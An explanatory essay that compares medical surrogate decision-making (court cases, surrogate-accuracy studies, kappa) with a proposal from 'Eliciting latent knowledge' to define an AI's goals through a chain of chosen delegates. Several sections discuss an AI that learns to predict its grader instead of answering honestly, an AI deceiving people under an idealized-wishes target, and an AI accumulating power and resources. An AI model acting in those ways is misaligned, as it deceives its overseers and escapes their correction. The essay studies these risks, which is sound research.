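# What medical proxy decisions teach about defining AI values through chosen delegates

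## How medicine decides for patients who cannot decide

When an adult is too ill to make a medical decision, somebody else has to make it. Suppose a 70-year-old widower has a major stroke that leaves him in a coma and on a ventilator. After some weeks, his doctors think he is unlikely to wake. He left no written instructions, so they ask his daughter what he would want.

Her position is common. At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to figures cited in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020). Medicine has had to work out who may speak for such patients and what that person should try to do. The answers bear on an idea from AI alignment, the field that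 tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some alignment researchers propose defining a powerful AI's goals by naming a person whose judgment the system should follow and letting that person work out what is good.

### Who speaks for the patient, and by what standard

The father lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical choice. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity only for a given matter at a given time, and only if some impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The law presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice alone does not prove otherwise. A man in a coma lacks capacity for every decision, but a woman with moderate dementia might be able to choose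 who should speak for her and yet be unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery.

A surrogate is anyone who makes medical decisions for a patient who lacks capacity. If the patient picked that person while capable, usually in a document called a durable power of attorney for health care, the person is a designated surrogate (also called a health care proxy or agent). If the patient picked nobody, most US states have doctors go down a fixed list of relationships to find a default surrogate (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). The daughter is a default surrogate because her father chose nobody and she is next on the list.

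An advance directive is a document in which a person who is still capable of making decisions gives treatment instructions, appoints a surrogate, or does both. The instructions are called a living will. The US statutory definition in the Federal Register (1995) covers both instructions and appointments, and the American Medical Association (AMA) ethics opinion *Advance Directives* (2022) also includes oral statements. A living will tries to settle treatment decisions in advance, while appointing a surrogate settles only who will make them.

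Batteux and colleagues set out the usual order of steps for a surrogate like the daughter. If the patient left instructions, she follows them. If not, she applies substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If she knows too little to do that, she applies the best interests standard and chooses what is best for the patient.

The AMA describes what a proxy should consider under each standard. For substituted judgment, the evidence includes the patient's recorded preferences, his views about how life should be lived, the way he told his own life story, and his attitudes toward sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The daughter might remember what he said when his brother was on a ventilator, or how he reacted to being helped in the bath after a hip operation. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy considers the pain a treatment causes, the benefit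 it could bring, the impairments it might leave, and the quality of life as the patient experiences it. This is the only standard available for someone who never had capacity.

The AMA treats an advance directive as evidence to use in substituted judgment, not as a separate step before it. In most cases this changes nothing, but it is a reminder that someone still has to decide what the written words mean for the particular patient. A surrogate's decision is not final either. Doctors should bring in an ethics committee if the decision is clearly not what the patient would have chosen, if nobody could reasonably think it good for the patient, or if it mainly serves the surrogate's own interests.

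### Quinlan, Cruzan and the law since

The legal idea that a family may speak for a patient in this way dates fairly precisely to the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey. One night in April 1975 she stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods. She never regained awareness, and a respirator kept her alive. Her father asked the courts to make him her guardian, with express power to have the respirator switched off. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor and the state all opposed him.

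He won his appeal to the Supreme Court of New Jersey (*In re Quinlan*, 1976). The judges reasoned that Karen would have a right to refuse the respirator if she could wake and understand her condition. They found that her father had no such right of his own. So that Karen would not lose her right by losing consciousness, they let her guardian and family "render their best judgment" on whether she would use it.

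Witnesses had testified to what Karen said about other people on life support, but the court set the testimony aside as too remote and impersonal to show her choice. Oddly, it then trusted her family to work out an answer that it did not think the evidence could establish. The judges also thought that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves. This used a guess about people in general in place of knowledge about Karen, as statistical predictors would do decades later.

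Other state courts adopted different standards. In 1977, Massachusetts judges applied substituted judgment to a 67-year-old man with leukemia who had been profoundly disabled all his life. New York's highest court called such reasoning unrealistic in 1981, and in 1988 it rejected substituted judgment outright, requiring decisions to rest on what the patient had actually expressed. In 1985, New Jersey set out three grounds for stopping treatment, to be considered in order. The first was clear evidence of the patient's wishes, the second was some trustworthy evidence of those wishes combined with a heavy burden of suffering, and the third was suffering alone. If none applied, treatment continued.

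In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed these rulings without choosing among them. Nancy Cruzan had crashed her car in January 1983 and gone an estimated 12 to 14 minutes without oxygen. Her parents later asked the hospital to stop feeding her by tube. Their main evidence was that about a year before the accident she had told a housemate she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri's highest court found this evidence insufficient. The justices upheld its ruling five to four, holding that a state may require "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes before anyone withdraws treatment.

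The majority reasoned partly that wrongly withdrawing treatment is harder to correct than wrongly continuing it. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, new evidence or new medicine may still allow the mistake to be corrected, but a wrongful withdrawal cannot be undone. The justices also accepted that the Cruzans were caring parents, but saw "no automatic assurance" that the family's view would match the patient's.

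The Court did not decide what would have happened if Cruzan had appointed someone to make decisions for her. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result, thought the Constitution might well require states to honor such an appointment, because so few people leave explicit instructions. She cited a 1988 survey in which 56% of respondents had told their families what they would want in an irreversible coma, and 15% had filled out a living will.

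Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act the same year. It requires hospitals, nursing homes, hospices and certain other providers that take Medicare or Medicaid money to tell adults in writing about their right to make an advance directive, note in the medical record whether they have one, and treat them the same either way (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The Act does not require anyone to write a directive, and many people still have not written one.

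In England and Wales, by contrast, anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests. In its explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the government describes this as an objective test rather than one of substituted judgment. The decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but none automatically outweighs the rest. Batteux and colleagues describe British law as a combination of substituted judgment and best interests. That is a fair account of what a decision-maker has to consider, but it makes it less clear that best interests is the deciding standard.

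An English patient can appoint someone too, through a lasting power of attorney. But the attorney must also decide in the patient's best interests, can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it, and must respect any valid advance decision by the patient to refuse a treatment. The daughter has no such document, so the doctors would consult her about her father, but she would not make the decision.

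### The same difficulty in AI

Anyone who builds a capable AI system has to give it a goal, and value specification is the problem of stating what that goal should be. The usual cautionary tale is King Midas, who prized wealth, measured it in gold, and wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the story to argue that value specification is hard because most human values are implicit, so people rely on them without noticing. Midas didn't mention that he wanted to keep eating because he had never thought of it as a preference.

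*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) splits the problem into a normative part (what the target should be), an epistemic part (what people in fact want, and what an action will lead to) and a dynamic part (the target changes). The daughter faces all three on a small scale. She has to decide whether to go by her father's old opinions or by his comfort now, work out what those opinions were, and consider whether the stroke would have changed them.

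Writing everything down in advance does not remove the difficulty. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit situations that the AI system's own operation creates. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Shalowitz and colleagues note that no advance directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every clinical scenario. A man who wrote "no machines" may not have been thinking of a week on a ventilator for a pneumonia he would probably survive.

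A patient can get around this by appointing someone who will be there to assess the situation when it arises. The corresponding approach in AI, indirect normativity, specifies a system's goals by naming a process that would work them out, without listing them. The Alignment Research Center sketched one version in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. To judge the far future well, people would need facts and concepts that nobody has yet; the report's example is whether some alien form of life matters morally. But a person can judge whether they would trust themselves as they will be tomorrow, fed and unharmed. So the person picks a delegate, by default that near-future self, whose judgment will count in place of their own. That delegate picks another, and the last one in the chain judges outcomes. The group offered this as an illustration and did not insist that it was desirable as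 it stood.

Naming a judge addresses only part of the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the principal-agent model from economics to AI, and traces misalignment to badly specified objectives or unequal information. A trusted judge may help with the objective but does not close the information gap. The daughter cannot see into her father's mind, and a person choosing a delegate may not know what the AI knows. Most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about that gap, and the delegation scheme assumes it is already closed.

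### Appointing, predicting and deciding

"She speaks for him" can mean that he chose her, that she knows what he would say, or that she has the final word. These are separate acts. Appointing someone gives them authority. Predicting means making a factual guess about what someone else would say, and anyone can do it and be wrong. Deciding commits the patient to a course of treatment.

The law already treats appointing a proxy and predicting what the patient would choose as separate matters. Quinlan's family got the power to decide although she had appointed nobody. Cruzan's parents had some evidence for their prediction of what she would want, but the justices held that a state need not let it settle the matter. In England, an attorney appointed by the patient must choose by the patient's best interests, so even a perfect prediction of the patient's answer would not be enough.

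People's choices for someone else can also differ from what they predict that person would want. Batteux and colleagues review experiments in which people avoided a risk of death for someone else more than they would for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person's preferences were similar to their own.

In the team's own study, twelve couples, most in their sixties and seventies, imagined emergencies in which a burdensome treatment had between a 90% and a 10% chance of working. With one atypical couple excluded, participants accepted treatment for their partner at chances of recovery about nine percentage points lower than they required for themselves. In interviews, they overwhelmingly said they had meant to follow their partner's wishes. These results are harder to interpret because the sample is tiny and the researchers did not separately ask participants to predict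 what their partner would choose. The study therefore can't show whether participants misjudged their partner's wishes or knowingly overrode them.

Most of the evidence on surrogates is about how well they predict what patients want. In the 16 studies that Shalowitz and colleagues summarize, researchers asked patients what they would want in hypothetical scenarios and asked surrogates to guess the answers. One scenario was very close to the father's. The surrogates guessed correctly about two-thirds of the time. That figure doesn't measure what surrogates would do at a bedside, or how much a patient would mind a wrong guess from someone they had picked.

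In the AI proposal, a person appoints a delegate, the AI predicts what the delegate would conclude, and that conclusion decides the matter. The AI has to predict because the delegate is in the future and can't be asked. The delegate does not try to guess what the original person would have said, as a surrogate under substituted judgment does, because the reason to choose someone wiser is that the delegate may come to disagree with that person. Findings about prediction therefore bear much more on the AI's task, and on how well people can foresee what a chosen delegate will do, than on the quality of the delegate's own judgment.

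Medicine has data on assumptions that a delegation scheme has to make. Those 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers, tested, for example, whether a stand-in you chose yourself understands you better than one the law assigns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* sketches a delegation scheme but presents no data on it.

But the questions were narrow. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, and the researchers could check every guess against the patient's own answer. Guesses about the long-run future can't be checked this way. A surrogate also works among doctors who explain the options and committees that can step in, and her authority ends when the patient recovers or dies, whereas a powerful AI's goals would affect every kind of choice, with no fixed end. If people misjudge what a spouse of forty years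 would want done about a ventilator, that is a reason to doubt their foresight on larger matters, but because of these differences, accurate guesses would have been only weak grounds for trusting it.

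## Defining an AI's goals through a chain of delegates

In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows, a narrower problem than what an AI should aim at. They put the delegation scheme in an appendix to show that honest answers to fairly ordinary questions might be enough to give a powerful AI a sensible goal, even if nobody can yet say what a good far future looks like.

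### The honest AI that the scheme needs

Their running example is an AI that operates the defenses of a vault with a diamond in it. Before the AI acts, a prediction model takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show, and people approve the sequences that end with the diamond on screen. But some sequences end that way because a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. A model that correctly forecasts the faked picture must in some sense contain the information that the tampering would occur. The three researchers want it to report the tampering when someone asks.

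One could train the AI on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and reward correct answers. But two different ways of answering would earn the same reward. The AI might translate what it has worked out into terms people understand, or it might predict what a person watching the video would conclude. These give the same answers except when the video would mislead a person, and those are the cases where people need the AI's help.

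The delegation scheme assumes that somebody has found a way to make an AI truthfully answer any question about a predicted future that has a clear answer in terms people already have. Examples are "Is the diamond still there?", "Did I eat today?" and "Is that really me on the camera?" It would be no use asking the AI how good an action's consequences are, because that question is far outside what this kind of honesty covers. The AI also couldn't explain considerations that people would need new concepts to understand.

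An AI that chooses among actions needs a way to rank outcomes. This is usually a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Most people can compare two versions of tomorrow, and the scheme builds the whole function from comparisons of that kind, since nobody today can assign numbers to outcomes in the year 2500.

### From tomorrow's self to the final delegate

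Suppose Ruth has an AI of this kind, which the three researchers call M. M considers many possible actions and can predict the world that would follow from each. Most of these worlds contain people Ruth could hand her judgment to, especially herself a little later.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a small example in which M locks a door in one possible world and leaves it unlocked in another. Ruth must compare the two versions of herself who would exist tomorrow. She asks M about the next 24 hours and learns that she eats as usual in the first world but misses a meal in the second, so she prefers the Ruth who ate. She considers only what happens to each candidate and how much she likes it, without trying to predict where the locked door leads in ten years. She can also ask M whether the future Ruth she sees on camera is really as she appears.

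Ruth does this across all the worlds M is considering, and her favorite candidate becomes the first delegate, H1. Then H1 picks a favorite from the same set of worlds, and that person is H2. Ruth can't ask H1, so M has to predict whom H1 would pick after asking M questions of her own. M identifies H3, H4 and every later delegate the same way. After many rounds, M predicts how much the final delegate would like each action open to it today, and takes the one she would like best.

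H(n+1) is the person M predicts H(n) would choose. M takes the action it predicts H(limit), the last person in the series, would like most. Only the first choice comes from a living person who can answer for herself. If each handover covered one day, M would need about 3,650 handovers to reach a version of Ruth who is ten years older.

Later delegates will understand things Ruth can't, but she doesn't have to know what they will conclude. She has to trust the next delegate, who has to trust the one after that.

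Ruth usually chooses her own later self, but she might choose someone else if she were about to die or thought that person would "make wiser decisions". A footnote adds that she would usually do better to think for longer before handing over the decision, even if she suspects the other person is wiser.

Medicine mostly deals with this exception. Patients appoint a health care proxy because they may lose the ability to decide and not regain it in time, or at all. Evidence about chosen surrogates therefore bears on the rarer case, in which Ruth picks another person. The usual case calls for evidence about how patients' own wishes change and whether they would want the later wishes to count.

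The missed meal is a slightly odd reason to trust one person's judgment over another's, and people don't choose medical proxies on that basis. In a footnote, the three researchers define the favorite as the candidate whose decisions one trusts most, but in the main text they compare candidates by how much one likes what happened to each. These two standards can favor different candidates, since a year of hardship might leave someone wiser and a comfortable year might not. For two nearly identical Ruths a day apart, the meal is probably a fair sign of which world is going better, but it is little help in deciding whose judgment to follow when the candidates differ more. In another footnote, the researchers suggest that in a fuller version every delegate would consider both whom to trust and how good the world around them is.

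The simple procedure also leaves out chance. In a realistic version, Ruth picks a probability distribution over delegates, a random member of that group evaluates the next distribution, and someone has to decide how to combine the verdicts of delegates who disagree. Some delegates will end up in bad situations, such as having no food for the night, and will wish the AI had acted differently earlier. M ought to use that information now, but accounting for it makes the scheme much more complicated.

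M also has to answer questions such as what Ruth would say next week if M took one action today and a different one later. The three researchers aren't sure it is reasonable to expect this of M. They think it plausible only because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities anyway, at least implicitly. Ruth would have help with her part. For instance, she could listen to two AI systems argue over which candidate to pick, and each would have to support its predictions by asking M questions.

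### What else has to be true

Besides honest answers, *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists four assumptions that the scheme can't do without:

- An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content with AI systems that mostly wait for future humans to work out what is good, and meanwhile provide the basics as people now understand them. Providing the basics doesn't stop the AI from acquiring resources.
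- The AI can do basic reasoning about what humans want and what future humans will say.
- The humans in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about the situation they are in.

The first two are about competition. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a world where other AI systems that don't care about people are trying to gain power. Ruth's AI has to keep up with those systems, so it gathers resources as they would and holds the resources until people know what to do with them. Medicine offers no evidence on whether an AI could do this.

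These assumptions also leave M with less to predict than it might seem. The three researchers expect M to foresee that future people will be unhappy if they end up powerless, but not to forecast in any detail what distant people will think. This takes about as much foresight as an AI would need to seek power for itself. In the near term, then, M would protect people, preserve options and leave the hard questions for later, and would hardly use the delegates' opinions. The justices in the Cruzan case reasoned somewhat similarly when they preferred errors that someone could still correct.

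This makes the scheme easier to believe, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe and how much present comfort to give up for future options. For example, a hospital that keeps every option open for an unconscious patient may be keeping him on a ventilator he would have hated.

Evidence about patients and families can most directly challenge the fourth assumption. "Basically reasonable" is a modest standard, but every delegate has to meet it, including people in circumstances nobody has yet experienced. The three researchers say it isn't at all clear that the process leads somewhere good, since small errors could add up from one delegate to the next, but they reply that people who grow and change without AI run much the same risk. They also describe the definition as "not intended to be fully precise or to necessarily be desirable", so it would be unfair to attack it as a finished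 design, but it is specific enough to show which facts about people it depends on.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Indirect normativity is older than the delegation scheme. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it through Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would want with the right information his volition, and proposes that a powerful AI act on the volition of humanity as a whole. That volition is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together, to the extent that their resulting wishes agree.

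An AI following this proposal would work out the improved wishes itself, from a model of people's minds. In the 2021 scheme, the improvement happens through a series of people, each of whom picks the next. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might not be able to understand a wish extrapolated far enough. The delegates can be seen as a way to cover a long distance in steps short enough for each person to approve the next. The 2021 scheme also differs in starting with one person, although Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it would work in much the same way for a firm or a neighborhood.

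Yudkowsky also wanted distant wishes to count more as warnings than as instructions. If people's far-off selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now follow, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. The 2021 procedure doesn't discount distant wishes in this way. M takes the action that the final delegate would like most, however strange her reasons would seem to Ruth.

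Yudkowsky sets a much tighter limit for ordinary life. Someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. The rule is sensible, but surrogates can't follow it. The daughter of the man in the coma can't ask her father whether he agrees with her guess.

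Christiano's own first attempt came eight years after Yudkowsky's. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form of such definitions, in which the utility of a world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

Most proposals leave the process vague, but Christiano (2012) specified one precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He thought it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

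*Formalizing value extrapolation* summarizes the recipe as taking an emulation of a human brain, putting it in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The resources are a computer with unlimited power. No real machine could carry out the calculation, so the AI would have to reason about the likely result. People can already do a little of this reasoning. For example, it seems safe to say without running any emulation that the final values would not favor torturing people.

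The 2012 version relies on a single mind in an imaginary world. In the 2021 version, the delegates live in possible futures of the real world, with other people around them and an AI protecting them. This looks like an improvement, given the objections readers raised in 2012. One reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of his life deciding whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. He might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the emulated person could use the computer to build a pleasant environment and create company. He also granted that someone who realized he was in a hypothetical situation might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

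### Why Christiano changed the design

After the 2021 proposal appeared, a reader who had criticized the earlier version asked Christiano online what the new one was meant to fix. Christiano was mainly worried that an AI might be clever enough to gain power but unable to reason about a definition as abstract as the earlier one. He also worried, to a lesser extent, that the hypothetical thinker in that definition would be so unlike any real person that he might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

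The discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation* includes an argument for the main worry. The 2012 definition would include brain-scan data from which the AI could in principle reconstruct the person. A commenter proposed replacing those data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code that fits only the original data and that nobody can feasibly unscramble. A computer with unlimited power could still find the data by trying every possibility, so the definition would pick out exactly the same values. People would still be confident that those values forbid torture, but the AI, with only the hash, couldn't work out even that.

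A definition can therefore be exact and still give an AI almost no guidance. Someone replied that the AI could learn about people by watching them or asking them questions. The commenter doubted this, partly because nobody has a formal definition of torture to give the AI when it asks.

The 2021 version is meant to avoid the problem by using only questions that an AI should already be able to answer. Some are easy predictions about people, such as whether they would rather eat or go hungry. Others are predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make for its own purposes. Christiano also liked that the delegates would be people living real lives under the protection of their AI. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were part of a thought experiment.

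The same reader wasn't satisfied, because a chain of preferences might lead to a person in a world that the AI considers extremely unlikely. An AI seeking power has good reason to understand the futures it expects but little reason to understand others, so it might have no idea what such a person would say. Christiano answered that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. Very alien people worried him too, because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. He repeated that the AI would reason about future people only in abstract terms and couldn't predict any particular thing they would say.

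That answer deals with the objection by limiting who can be a delegate. The limit is reasonable, but it makes the scheme less ambitious. Ruth must now choose among people M can predict, rather than handing over to the wisest person in any world M can model. Wiser delegates may be harder to predict from M's information about people today.

The reader also wondered how anyone would get the final delegate's opinion of what Ruth's AI should do today. That delegate would be busy with her own life. Copying her into a simulation and explaining the situation would bring back the problem with the 2012 version, since the copy would know that her world wasn't real. Christiano preferred to ask each delegate only what she wants her own future to look like. If the AI turns out to be badly placed to provide that future, that counts against the earlier actions that led there. He doubted that the strong form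 of this approach could work, in part because a delegate who spots an early mistake may keep quiet about it if correcting it would mean she never exists.

### What has become of the idea

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center hoped to make significant progress on honest AI within a year, either toward solving the problem or toward understanding clearly why it is hard. The three researchers also hoped to return to delegation in later articles. Five years later, the proposal's assumption about honesty gets the attention.

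Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the clearest account of why that assumption is demanding. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports that record temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. Its trainers can check its answers about rain, but they have no measurements of sunshine. They therefore can't reward it for answering honestly about the sun, although they want it to.

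They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the AI's own picture of the world. They prove that if the person or system grading the answers makes mistakes that the AI can learn to anticipate, every fully capable AI will end up predicting the grader instead of answering honestly. They also prove that even if the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some other situation, a training method that has no preference among equally capable AIs may produce one that predicts the grader. In their example, an AI learns to spot faulty code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn to predict what the engineer would think instead of judging whether the code works, and nobody would notice until it met a bug too subtle for the engineer.

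The second result shows that training based on an AI's behavior can't come with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that such training usually fails. It also doesn't cover methods that examine what is happening inside the AI, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to give feedback. Still, Ruth can't be certain, from good performance on questions she can check, that M is predicting what will happen to tomorrow's self. It may be predicting what she would believe if she watched the video. She would then pick the delegate whose day looks best on camera, and M would base every later prediction on that choice.

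Others also treat the problem as unsolved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that remain hard to supervise, unlike failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks. Christiano has returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director. In his announcement, *returning to arc*, he says he will focus on finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. Because he tries to look inside the AI, this work is at least aimed at the gap that the impossibility result leaves open, though it doesn't address whether people choose good delegates.

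Recent papers on what AI should aim at tend to cite coherent extrapolated volition as a precursor and then depart from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) rejects the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, and favors working with many actors who pursue different goals now. *Position* (2026) still favors idealized wishes over present ones, but sets minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even idealized wishes may not override. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of some kindly deception, whereas the standards in *Position* forbid this.

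Both criticisms also apply to the 2021 scheme. The final delegate's verdict is decisive, so if she approved of deceiving Ruth, nothing in the basic procedure would stop M from doing it. A floor would help and would take little away from the scheme, which only works if M is honest with Ruth.

### Where medical evidence can test the scheme

The steps that depend on ordinary facts about people are easier to test than the others, because patients, families and doctors already go through something like them. Medicine can't show whether an AI answers honestly or whether it could compete with rivals. It also has no counterpart to the last step, in which someone many handovers away judges an action taken today.

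| Step in the delegation scheme | Medical question that tests it | What would count against the step |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks a delegate | Whom do patients choose to decide for them, and what do they expect of that person? | Patients often choose people who turn out to be poorly suited to the task |
| The AI predicts what a delegate would choose | How well can relatives, doctors or machines predict another person's wishes? | Predictions are often wrong, or lean consistently in one direction |
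| The delegate is usually one's own later self | Do patients' wishes change with time and illness, and do patients want the later wishes to count? | People come to hold views that they would earlier have refused to be bound by |
| Each delegate picks the next | What happens when a surrogate hands the decision to someone else? | The decision ends up with someone the patient would not have trusted |

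## How accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes

When a man is in a coma, doctors ask his daughter what he would want because they assume she has a fair idea. Shalowitz and colleagues note that nobody can find out what treatment incapacitated patients want, so researchers test surrogates by comparing their answers with those of patients who can still respond.

### The standard experiment

To measure surrogate accuracy, researchers separately ask a patient and the person who would probably speak for them (the surrogate) about the same hypothetical illnesses. For each illness, the patient says whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the surrogate predicts the patient's answer. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match, so a daughter who correctly predicts seven of her father's ten answers scores 70%.

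The scoring leaves out reasons and strength of feeling. If a father refused a ventilator after long hesitation, and his daughter predicted a refusal because she thinks he hates hospitals, her prediction still counts as a match.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68% of the time. The 95% confidence interval of 63% to 72% applies to the average, and individual surrogates may be far more or less accurate. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

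Accuracy depended a good deal on the patient's condition. Surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, for example whether to attempt CPR if the patient's heart stopped tomorrow. For dementia and for stroke they were right 58% of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. This is a problem because dementia and severe stroke are among the main reasons patients need a surrogate.

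Surrogates' errors had no consistent direction. They sometimes predicted that patients would want more treatment than they did, and sometimes less. Doctors therefore can't correct for these errors as they could if families always overstated the wish for treatment.

Asking a doctor instead would probably produce less accurate predictions. Families predicted better than physicians in the 2006 review, and Druley, Ditto and Moore (1993) summarized earlier research as showing that physicians' predictions were usually no more accurate than chance. Patients expect much more accuracy from both. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), chronically ill elderly patients considered CPR in their current health and in progressive dementia. About 90% thought their physician would represent their wishes accurately, and 87% thought a family member would. Actual agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, depending on the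 scenario and who was predicting. Only 16% of the patients had discussed resuscitation with the family member, and 7% with the physician.

### Whether the figure has moved since 2006

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, examined 25 studies and concluded that agreement between surrogates and patients was poor, but cautioned that the methods varied in quality and the results might not generalize. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, reports that surrogates often don't know which treatments patients want.

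*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful of the later reviews for comparing numbers. It found 26 articles on how well surrogates know patients' preferences and values. Among the results reported as percentages, the median was 71%, and about half fell between 64% and 75%.

These figures don't show that accuracy for dementia rose from 58% to 71%, because several studies report an average over many illnesses, and some date from the 1990s, a period the 2006 review had already covered. The percentages also measure different things. In one study, 75% is the rate at which patients and surrogates agreed about which planning steps they had taken, such as having a conversation about care, not the rate at which surrogates predicted patients' wishes. In another, caregivers correctly judged the importance of 33% of the patient's values.

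Even among the studies in the review that asked about treatment, accuracy varied widely. In one, surrogates were 71% accurate for severe dementia and 36% accurate for stroke. In another, with 60 patient-surrogate pairs, average accuracy was only 39%. It was again highest for the patient's current health (51%), and lower for severe stroke with coma (36%) and cancer (30%).

Some of this variation comes from how answers are scored. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analyzed answers from 667 Swiss people over 50 about their partners. Respondents used a four-point scale to predict how important 11 general matters were to their partner, such as dying at a place of one's choosing or not being a burden. On average, they got 5.1 of the 11 exactly right, or 46%. When the researchers counted any answer on the correct side of the scale as right, the same people averaged 8.6,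 or 78%.

Surrogates score lower under a stricter rule that requires them to get several answers right. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on a study of 349 patients and their surrogates, led by Terri Fried of Yale. Patients rated three outcomes of a serious illness, including severe physical disability and severe cognitive disability, as acceptable or unacceptable. Only 21% of surrogates knew the patient's views on all three. A surrogate with an independent 60% chance of being right on each outcome would be right on all three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the 21% is compatible with ordinary accuracy on single questions.

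In Fried's study, 75% of the surrogates were extremely confident, which scoring can't explain away. In the Swiss survey, more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Surrogates in that survey who felt they knew their partner's general wishes "very well" did score higher than those who felt they didn't, but only by about two-thirds of a point out of 11. A doctor can therefore learn a little from a surrogate's claim to know exactly what the patient would want, but much less than the surrogate thinks.

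On the whole, research since 2006 gives no good reason to replace "about two-thirds" with another number for yes-or-no choices about treatment. Clayton and colleagues looked for research on whether 71% is high or low and found none. The answer depends on how accurately someone who didn't know the patient could predict the same choices.

### What the percentage leaves out

Take an invented example with 100 patients, each with a surrogate, and one treatment. Thirty patients would accept it. The surrogates predict acceptance for 40 patients, and they match the patient's answer in 68 cases. These numbers fix the whole table:

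| | Patient accepts | Patient refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts acceptance | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| Surrogate predicts refusal | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Now suppose the surrogates had never met the patients and handed out their 40 acceptances and 60 refusals at random. On average, both would say "accept" in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of pairs and both would say "refuse" in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, so they would match 54% of the time. Knowing the patients improved on this by 14 percentage points, out of the 46 that were available. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is the ratio of the two:

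kappa = (0.68 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.30

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random answers in the same proportions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, but by this measure they achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance.

Someone who always answered "refuse" would do better still, with 70 matches, but would be wrong about all 30 patients who wanted the treatment. The surrogates recognized 19 of those 30. Whether their extra errors are acceptable depends on how bad it is to withhold a treatment someone wanted, compared with giving one that someone would have refused. Neither the percentage nor kappa reflects this comparison.

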